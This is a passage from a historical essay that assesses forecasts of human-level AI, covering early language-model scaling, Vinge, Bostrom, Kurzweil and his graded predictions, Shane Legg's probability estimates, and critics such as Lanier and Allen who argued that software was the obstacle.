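Better methods could do more with the same text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, combined several known improvements and cut perplexity by 38 to 50 per cent compared with a standard three-word model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Errors in speech recognition fell by only 8.9 per cent. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, lists later results on a shared test set of a billion words. A five-word Kneser-Ney model had a perplexity of 67.6. With no additional text, a neural network reached 51.3, about a quarter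 lower. A newer counting method, which also used sequences with some words skipped, was close behind at 52.9, and a combination of all the models reached 41.0.

### Many words, little calculation

In these experiments, the amount of data grew greatly while the calculation for each word stayed small. To build a five-word model, a program adds one to about five counters for each word it reads, or about 10¹³ additions for two trillion words. Even if sorting and storing the counts took a hundred times as much work, the total would be about 10¹⁵ operations, a ten-thousandth of what it took to train the image network ResNet-152.

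The difficulty was mostly memory. Dean's counts filled 1.5 terabytes and had to be spread over hundreds of machines, and translating one sentence took between 100,000 and a million lookups. A larger table holds more sequences, but predicting a word with it takes no more computation than with a small one. An ordinary neural network uses every weight in every prediction, so a larger network also needs more computation for each word. The experiments of 2001 and 2007 therefore could not show whether a learning system becomes more intelligent with more compute.

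None of these researchers forecast human-level AI from their curves, and the curves gave them no basis for it. No level of accuracy at choosing between "among" and "between" marks the point where a program begins to reason, and a BLEU score measures only how closely a translation matches the wording of other translations. Banko and Brill made the more modest proposal that the field build larger collections of labelled text and spend less time comparing methods on small ones.

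## 1993 to 2005: Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Three writers used the curve for computer hardware to predict when human-level AI would arrive, which language researchers did not do with their own curves. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, Nick Bostrom a philosopher, and Kurzweil an inventor who had worked on speech recognition. The evidence of their forecasts comes mostly from what they published at the time, but for Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, it comes from passages quoted by reviewers and critics.

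### Vinge's thirty years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail once such minds drove progress. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

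Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three needed better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he based his forecast largely on that trend. He reported a debate about the brain's computing power from a workshop that Thinking Machines held in August 1992, but gave no estimate of his own. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. A few others suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people assume, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

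Ten to forty years from the workshop is 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence, which still has four years left. The small difference between the ranges left very little time to write the software, although Vinge expected many false starts and thought self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. He also described how his forecast could fail. If neurons were as powerful as the last group suspected, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complicated chips, and no machine would ever become self-aware.

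### Bostrom's two bounds

Bostrom did the calculation that Vinge had left out. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set an upper bound by counting signals:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. For the lower bound he took Moravec's 10¹⁴. He thought the true figure might well be far below the upper bound, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

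The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Computing power would have to double six times to reach the lower bound, which Bostrom expected to happen between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether each doubling took 12 or 18 months. He expected supercomputers to reach the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of their own.

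Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. He thought that typing facts into a program by hand would not convince sceptics, but that a machine could learn as a child does if it had the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a supply of experience. Cameras and microphones could already provide the experience. The initial structure would be a serious obstacle if each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, but he cited evidence that the cortex is flexible. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the cortex that normally handles vision can help them read Braille by touch. He concluded that the brain might need only two or three learning rules, and his "wild guess" was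 that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

Bostrom was right to expect learning to succeed where hand-entered knowledge had not, but he underestimated backpropagation. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and scaled badly beyond that. He also doubted that anyone could supply the detailed error signals it needs outside a few well-defined tasks. The large networks that later succeeded use backpropagation, and predicting the next word provides an error signal for almost any text.

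Bostrom's predicted dates for hardware held up well. In a 2005 postscript, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which exceeded his lower bound, and that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. By 2020, a thousand V100 chips costing roughly $10 million could reach his upper bound when running at full speed.

People often cite Bostrom's 1998 paper as a forecast of superintelligence by 2033, because its abstract outlines "the case for believing" that superintelligence will arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2008 Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. His later explanation is weaker evidence of what he believed in 1998, but it fits the original wording.

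### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Bostrom doubted that anyone could rely on Moore's law for more than about fifteen years. Kurzweil thought that computing would keep improving exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth would itself rise. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology evolves as living things do, with each stage providing the tools to make the next, and that success attracts more money, which speeds up the growth.

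Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by the time he wrote it was doubling every year. Chips were the fifth technology on this curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law in the strict sense to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

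*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the mathematics. V is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t).

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, and assumed that it multiplies the growth of knowledge:

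N = c₃ exp(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV, so ln W = constant + (c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t).

The logarithm of W now grows exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. A slip in the derivation in his 2001 essay leads to a final formula in which the logarithm grows only as the square of time. Double exponential growth does follow from his assumptions, but the assumptions are questionable. If each improvement in chips takes more research than the last, knowledge will grow more slowly than the equations imply.

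Dan Luu, who compared the records of several futurists, objects that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what produced it. In Luu's account, a data point from before silicon chips bends the fitted curve upwards, and semiconductor engineers of the time already expected the unusually fast growth to be temporary. Luu is partly relying on memory, but later prices support the objection.

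### When $1,000 would buy a brain

Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure and lies within the range Carlsmith later gave. Kurzweil called it conservatively high and thought that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years.

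Kurzweil was already using this figure in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (1992), a column for *Library Journal*. He started from a specialised neural computer made by Ricoh, which was about 150 million times slower than a brain. He assumed that the number of circuits and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, so total power would quadruple. At that rate, a personal neural computer would match the brain in 2012. If he had assumed that total power would only double every 18 months, the same calculation would have given 2033.

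Critics and reviewers report different computer prices from Kurzweil's 1999 book. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) quotes a passage predicting that a $4,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) would match the brain in 2019. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *'Human' machines*, gives the price as $1,000. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists his predicted dates and gives 2020 as the year when $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

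The essay of 2001 and the appendix of 2005 use the same formula for S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

In 2000 this gives 2.5 billion, and in 2023 about 10¹⁶.

| Source | Brain's speed, calculations per second | Computer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Personal neural computer | 2012 |
| 1999 book, quoted by Future and Cosmos | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $4,000 | 2019 |
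| Kurzweil, 2001, main text | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Personal computer | About 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2001, formula | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2023 |
| Appendix, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2023 |

Kurzweil's lower estimate, from 2005, is for what he called functional simulation, which reproduces what each region of the brain does without copying every cell. Halving the estimate hardly changed the date, because in his formula computing power per dollar doubles every 11 months by 2023. He estimated that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2031.

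### Brain scans, reading machines and 2045

Kurzweil agreed with his critics that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. He preferred to get the software by copying the brain's design. He thought researchers could cut a frozen brain into very thin slices and record every neuron and connection, and that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells could scan the brain from inside its capillaries. In the 1992 column he had suggested a less demanding approach, which was to scan parts of a brain to find the general pattern of connections and then build networks with the same pattern.

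In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) takes this as his reason for thinking the software would be ready in time. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of this work with that of hardware, so his argument gives no date for the software. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later disputed that understanding of the brain grows exponentially.

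According to The Christian Science Monitor's review, Kurzweil expected scanners capable of recording an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025, but nobody has yet mapped all the connections in a human brain.

His 2001 essay also mentions a route much closer to what happened. He expected computers to be able to read and understand documents in the 2010s, and people could then have them read all the world's literature. Today's language models did learn from an enormous amount of text, but they learned to understand language by reading, whereas he expected them to understand it first. He deserves only part of the credit, because he considered copying the brain the more compelling possibility.

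With both hardware and software in place, Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a separate calculation. AI Impacts describes it as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing.
2. A year's production will then come to at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains together.
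3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will itself buy 10²⁶, so a year's production will be a billion times the power of all human brains.

AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil gives no reason why the disruption should begin when machines reach a billion times human capacity rather than when they match it. The date of a billionfold advantage might serve as the latest date for some great change, but the choice of 2045 looks arbitrary. The dates in the book also conflict, since its appendix projects that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second only around 2049.

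### The hardware prediction in 2019

Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, the $999 graphics card that met Moravec's target in 2018, can also be used to test Kurzweil's. It performs 13.4 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers or 107.6 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Future and Cosmos estimates that $4,000 in 1999 was worth about $6,000 in 2019, which would buy six of the cards but not the rest of the computer.

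| What the buyer gets in 2019 | Shortfall at 32 bits | Shortfall at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One card, about $1,000 | 1,500 times too slow | 190 times too slow |
| Six cards, about $6,000 | 250 times too slow | 31 times too slow |

The 16-bit figures are the fairer test because Kurzweil was counting the simple calculations that a neural network performs at each connection, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. Even by the most favourable comparison, the hardware was 31 times too slow. Closing that gap takes five doublings, which means a delay of five years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, or ten if it doubles every two years.

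Part of the error came from the 1999 book, which was more optimistic than his later formula. For 2019 the formula gives 5.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, about five times the card's 16-bit speed. This is fairly good for a formula fitted to twentieth-century machines.

The claim that growth speeds up was less accurate. From the formula's 2.5 billion in 2000 to the card's speed in 2019, computing power for $1,000 doubled about every 15 months at 16 bits and every 18 months at 32 bits. In 2001, Kurzweil had put the doubling time at a year and expected it to keep falling. Growth remained exponential, helped by specialised hardware and lower precision, but it slowed.

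### Why the scores range from 7 to 94 per cent

In October 2010 Kurzweil published *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he graded the predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He counted 127 of 147 as correct, including 12 that he called "essentially" correct. In an earlier assessment, he had divided the same predictions into 108 items. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he marked 89 of these entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, 94 per cent in total.

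For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, had nine volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions from a list of 172 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, judged them more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with predictions for 2019, using 34 volunteers and 105 statements from the same book. About half of their judgements were "false".

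| Grader | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | No comparable figure |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | List on Wikipedia | 7% | No comparable figure |

Luu graded the predictions on a Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, an associate of Kurzweil, had cited when repeating the figure of 86 per cent. The 7 per cent therefore applies to a different set of predictions from the 86 per cent. Luu gave other futurists similar marks, including 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for Patrick Dixon.

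Some of the disagreement comes from deciding what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the points even though the only interesting part of the prediction was wrong. Graders also disagreed about how late a prediction could come true and still count, and about whether being on sale is enough to make a product typical. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that volunteers might not know about the newest technology, and that Kurzweil might think it more widespread than it is.

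These percentages do not measure how hard the predictions were, so a forecaster can raise such a score by adding safe statements. In his 2020 instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told volunteers to ignore difficulty, so that "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

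The volunteers' scores are more trustworthy than Kurzweil's own because he had a reputation to protect. The most informative comparison is between Armstrong's two studies, which used the same book and the same scale. The share of favourable judgements fell from 42 per cent for predictions ten years ahead to 24 per cent for those twenty years ahead. The two studies used different volunteers, but one would expect a fall if Kurzweil had assumed too high a rate of progress, since the error would grow with time.

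### Were his software predictions better?

A later comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* argues that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. It cites speech recognition, machine translation in ordinary conversation and the wide use of neural networks, all of which arrived in or shortly before 2019. It contrasts these with his forecast that computers would use carbon nanotubes, since chips were still made of silicon.

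Some of his predictions for 2019 that failed at the time also look better now. Future and Cosmos objected that nobody could talk to a "history teacher" program as they would to a person, and that people were not forming relationships with automated personalities. Both objections were reasonable in 2019, but within a few years people were using chatbots for both purposes. Glasses and contact lenses with three-dimensional displays still have not become the usual way to communicate, and life expectancy has not passed one hundred. The five predictions that every assessor in 2020 called false were all about lifelike virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and convincing artificial touch.

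The case for Kurzweil's software predictions is plausible but rests on selected examples. He also expected automated driving systems on most roads by 2019, and that prediction failed largely because of software. One reader who analysed the 2020 judgements statistically found no clear pattern to which predictions did well. At most, Kurzweil was better at predicting what software would do than when or how people would create it.

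### The 2029 forecast and the wager

In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported that Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity by 2045 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). It added that many experts thought the 2029 date too optimistic when he gave it in 1999.

He also bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The deadline is about three years away, so Kapor cannot have won yet. The outcome will depend heavily on how strict the test is. Turing's prediction concerned five minutes of conversation with an average interrogator, and a program that could pass that test might still fail a long examination by experts.

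Human-level AI is a harder target than the one set in the wager. In 2001 Kurzweil defined human levels of intelligence to include musical and artistic ability, responding appropriately to emotion, and moving through the physical world. By that definition, a system that converses fluently and proves new theorems would still have to control a capable robot before his forecast came true.

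## 1999 to 2011: Shane Legg's forecast for the 2020s

Kurzweil's 1999 book also influenced Shane Legg, who has expected human-level AI in the 2020s for most of his career. Legg finished a PhD on machine intelligence in 2008, later worked at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025 for ten years, and that sceptics would deny it when it happened. This blog post is the best evidence of his reasons because he wrote it before co-founding DeepMind and before large neural networks had succeeded.

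### Enough computing power, but no algorithm

Legg began with a graph of the fastest computers of the previous fifty years, measured by LINPACK, a benchmark that times a machine solving a very large set of linear equations with numbers accurate to about 16 digits. He predicted that growth would continue at roughly the same pace and that the fastest computers would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. Even if growth slowed after that, he expected 10²⁰ FLOP/s before 2030. A desktop computer with two high-end graphics cards could already perform about 10¹³ FLOP/s, and he had read that such cards could train some neural networks about a hundred times as fast as ordinary processors. He had always been a little sceptical of Kurzweil's claim of double exponential growth. He saw some evidence for it in his graph, but thought it unlikely to last much longer.

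He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would still help them search, as Moravec had argued in the 1970s, and would let them use less efficient algorithms.

The date Legg forecast in 2009 depended on how long it would take to find the algorithms. He did not estimate the brain's speed or calculate when a machine would match it, so the common description of him as a forecaster who simply extended the curve for computing power does not fit what he wrote.

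Simplified versions of Legg's forecast began to appear the same month. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Al Fin (2009) wrote that Legg expected computers with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to be commonplace by 2020, but Legg had predicted that speed only for the world's fastest machines.

One reader of Legg's post objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so hardware designers seemed to be taking the wrong approach. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed, so a core that runs ten times slower uses about a hundredth of the energy. A hundred such cores use as much energy as one full-speed core and do ten times as much work, provided the job divides into many small parts. Graphics chips were moving toward many slower cores. The brain is a far more extreme case, since its neurons fire only hundreds of times a second.

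### Clues from the brain

Legg was optimistic about algorithms mainly because of the neuroscience he had learned that year. He thought the brain looked like a sensible design for a general AI, and that researchers already understood one part of it, reinforcement learning, fairly well. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and comes to prefer those that lead to reward.

The brain seems to use a form of reinforcement learning called temporal difference learning, which works even when rewards come late. At each step, the learner predicts how much reward is still to come. One step later, it makes a better-informed prediction and uses the difference to correct the earlier one. A chess player who realizes one move later that a position was bad can learn from this before losing the game.

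Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with general intelligence. He answered that the brain uses it, so it could be an important part of a working design. He argued that each such hint from the brain greatly narrows the range of designs researchers need to consider.

He was much less confident about the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and expected research on it to be of little use to AI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years. This would be a generative model, which learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce similar data. One of his candidates was Hinton's deep belief network, a stack of layers that learn one at a time, each modelling the output of the layer below.

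Legg was right that researchers would build powerful generative models without first understanding the cortex. Today's language models are an example, and early versions existed by 2019. But they did not come from any of the methods he listed, and deep belief networks soon fell out of use. Developers do use reinforcement learning to improve language models, but only after training them to predict text, which gives them most of their knowledge.

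### The Halloween scenario

Legg had described a more dramatic version of this forecast two months earlier, in a talk to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. Wood (2009) summarised the talk two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be widely available, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms based on deep belief networks and understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well.

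Legg expected that many groups would then be working on brain-like AI, and that those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times as fast as their desktops. A program almost at the human level might suddenly become superintelligent when run on one. He expected nobody to have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

Legg described MC-AIXI, a simplified version of a theoretical agent called AIXI, as evidence that general learning programs were possible. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can do this, so MC-AIXI approximates it. MC-AIXI had learned noughts and crosses and a simple form of Pac-Man without any built-in strategy, and its developers were teaching it draughts. Success on such small problems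 was weak evidence for a forecast of superintelligence in little more than ten years.

Legg correctly predicted that there would be no reliable theory of AI safety by the early 2020s. But companies trained their most capable systems on large clusters from the start, so there was no sudden jump from a desktop to a machine a thousand times as fast.

### A distribution instead of a date

In his December post Legg still gave 2025 as the mode, the single most likely year. His mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities, was 2028, because he gave a substantial chance to the years between 2030 and 2040. His 90 per cent range was 2018 to 2036. On 31 December 2011 he kept the same mode and mean, called the distribution log-normal, and added the condition that nothing like a nuclear war happened first.

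This is not the same as a 50 per cent chance by 2028. The date with an even chance on either side is the median, which in a log-normal distribution falls between the mode and the mean. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with centre μ and width σ. Counting from the start of 2010, Legg's mode is 15 years and his mean is 18:

mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 15

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the mean by the mode gives exp(3σ²/2) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median, exp(μ), is about 17 years, or 2027. The cumulative probability reaches 63 per cent by the end of 2028.

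The curve's 90 per cent range is roughly 2019 to 2040 if 5 per cent of the probability falls outside it at each end. That range ends four years later than Legg's, but he may have measured his differently. The narrowest range that contains 90 per cent of the probability runs from about 2018 to 2037, which is very close to his.

Legg's answers in a written interview from about this time are harder to reconcile with the curve. Asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, he replied 2018, 2028 and 2050. His even-odds date of 2028 therefore comes from this interview, not the 2009 post. His answers leave a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI will come after 2050, whereas the fitted curve leaves less than 1 per cent.

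### Shulman's challenge

In the comments on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, questioned Legg's confidence. He thought that people with similar ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would give very different dates, and that Legg therefore needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he could put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

Legg answered that few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for general AI and also thought about exponential growth in computing. The very few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that they were probably a biased selection. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He added that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science, which he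 usually found shaky and speculative, although he had not had much exposure to it.

Shulman had the stronger argument. People who share all three of Legg's interests are likely to share his conclusion, so their agreement adds little support for it. A less selected group, 26 contributors to a book on emerging technologies that the US National Science Foundation backed, gave a much later date when surveyed. Their median forecast for AI equivalent to a human brain was 2085. Progress since then makes 2085 look far too late, but Shulman was asking what justified Legg's confidence in 2009, and Legg offered little beyond his own reading of the neuroscience.

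### How the hardware forecasts turned out

In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first computer to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on LINPACK. The fastest machine of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷. Legg's forecast for 2020 was therefore about two years early, or slightly more than double the actual figure, which is a good result for an eleven-year forecast of exponential growth.

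Legg's forecast of a computer reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s before 2030 will probably fail. China's LineShine led the November 2026 ranking with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500 (2026), which compiles the ranking, noted in June that LineShine was only the fifth machine to pass 10¹⁸. To meet the forecast, someone would have to build a computer 45 times as fast in about three years, but the record has only doubled since 2022. Based on figures that 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, the combined speed of all 500 machines on the list is just under a fifth of 10²⁰.

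Shilov (2026) points out in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that new hardware now goes mostly to AI data centres. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing power equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them reach 10²⁰ at full speed. The AI company xAI opened a cluster of that size in 2024. The cluster does not satisfy Legg's forecast, which was for LINPACK and its much more precise arithmetic, but AI developers got the number of operations he expected sooner than he forecast.

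His Halloween assumption about desktops was too optimistic. Even Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2022, the RTX 4090, reached only about a third of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

### The proto-AGI of 2019

In his post of 31 December 2011, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

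By the end of 2019, researchers had learning systems for each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them all. The closest match was Gato, a single neural network that Legg's company presented in 2022. It could describe images, hold a simple conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did not process sound, and it performed poorly on tasks very different from its training tasks. The prediction therefore did not come true on time, and Gato only partly fulfilled it. Somebody could perhaps have built such a system by 2019 if combining these abilities had been a priority, but Legg had predicted that it would exist, not that it would be possible.

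### From "human level" to "minimal"

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview with Patel, Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent. He recalled forming his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially, which would give people a strong incentive to find algorithms that could use them. It would then become possible in the 2020s to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

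This recollection makes Legg sound more like an early believer in scaling than his 2009 post does. The post does not mention the growth of training data, and much of it is about neuroscience, which he left out in 2023. His posts also date the forecast to 1999, two years before he remembered reading the book. He may have held both sets of reasons, but the post is better evidence of which ones he relied on in 2009. Even in 2023 he did not think scaling would be enough. He told Patel that language models lacked episodic memory (the ability to learn a specific fact quickly and keep it) and that fixing this would probably take a new architecture. He also thought real creativity would require models to search through possibilities.

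In a December 2025 interview for Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg gave the same odds for a more specific target, "minimal AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined this as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. On 25 November 2026 he reportedly raised his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to about 65 per cent. That figure is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than his posts and interviews.

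Each year without human-level AI leaves less time for it to arrive, so a forecaster who repeats the same odds for the same year has in effect changed his view. The last column of the table shows the odds implied by the 2009 log-normal curve, given that human-level AI has not yet arrived. It takes "by 2028" to mean by the end of that year.

| Date | Legg's estimate | Target | Chance on the 2009 curve |
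|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | AGI | 49% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI | 35% |
| November 2026 | About 65% before 2028 (second-hand) | Minimal AGI | 14% |

In 2023 Legg's estimate almost exactly matched his old curve. Since then he has become much more optimistic than the curve implies, either because recent progress impressed him or because minimal AGI is an easier target.

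Legg did not define "roughly human level" in 2009, so it is unclear how much easier minimal AGI is to reach. In the written interview he called the term vague, and said that a machine would surely be better than people at some things and worse at others. His 2023 definition, a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can, is close to minimal AGI. If he meant the same in 2009, the two targets are nearly the same.

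If Legg meant AI with the full range of human ability, his expected date is now several years later. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 he expected minimal AGI in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years after that, or between about late 2030 and late 2033. Those dates are within his original range of 2018 to 2036 but well after 2025, the year he had considered most likely.

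## 2000 to 2011: the objection that software was the obstacle

Legg thought in 2009 that software was the main obstacle to machine intelligence, and he was optimistic that researchers would soon overcome it. Critics of Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that software was the main obstacle but did not share Legg's optimism. They argued that running the wrong program on a faster computer only produces the same wrong answer sooner. Chips improve steadily because engineers keep refining a process they understand, but nobody has a similar process for producing ideas. Hardware prices therefore cannot show when intelligent machines will arrive.

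Faster hardware also helps little on some problems. If every extra step in a plan multiplies the possibilities by ten, a program that checks them all can look only three steps further ahead on a computer a thousand times as fast.

### Lanier's "Great Shame"

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the belief that Moore's law would improve software as well as make computers faster. He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers did not seem to write much better software as computers got much faster. As an example, he considered Linux, the industry's great hope in 2000, to be the same thing as Unix, an operating system he had hated in the 1970s. He also recalled that a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files ten years earlier, while his new, far faster laptop had to run overnight.

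Lanier gave several reasons for this. In many programs, the work grows faster than the amount of data. If a program compares every file with every other, doubling the number of files quadruples the work, so a computer twice as fast still takes twice as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections used to read them. In large programs, newer code has to work with old code. Lanier's main complaint was that software is "brittle", meaning that it breaks before it bends, and so "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics".

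He also considered whether a neural network might grow with Moore's law until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system. He doubted it, because in every example he knew, the parts of a system that can change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for instance, quickly become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. In a postscript about Kurzweil, he denied that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up.

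Most of Lanier's evidence came from operating systems and office software, which people write line by line. He conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. Both fields relied on statistics learned from data, which suggested a way to avoid brittleness. Partly joking, he also predicted that if hardware improved for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would be looking after computers, on "a planet of helpdesks". He did not foresee that large neural networks would learn to write software.

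### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review*. They wrote that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster". They thought that software capable of bringing the singularity about would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which researchers had barely begun to develop. Al Fin's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post from the same month, reproduces long passages of the article and of Kurzweil's reply.

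AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument down by three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying it without fully understanding it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045. They argued that even a good brain scan would be useless without knowledge of how the parts behave, and that AI research seemed far from its goal and was not improving exponentially.

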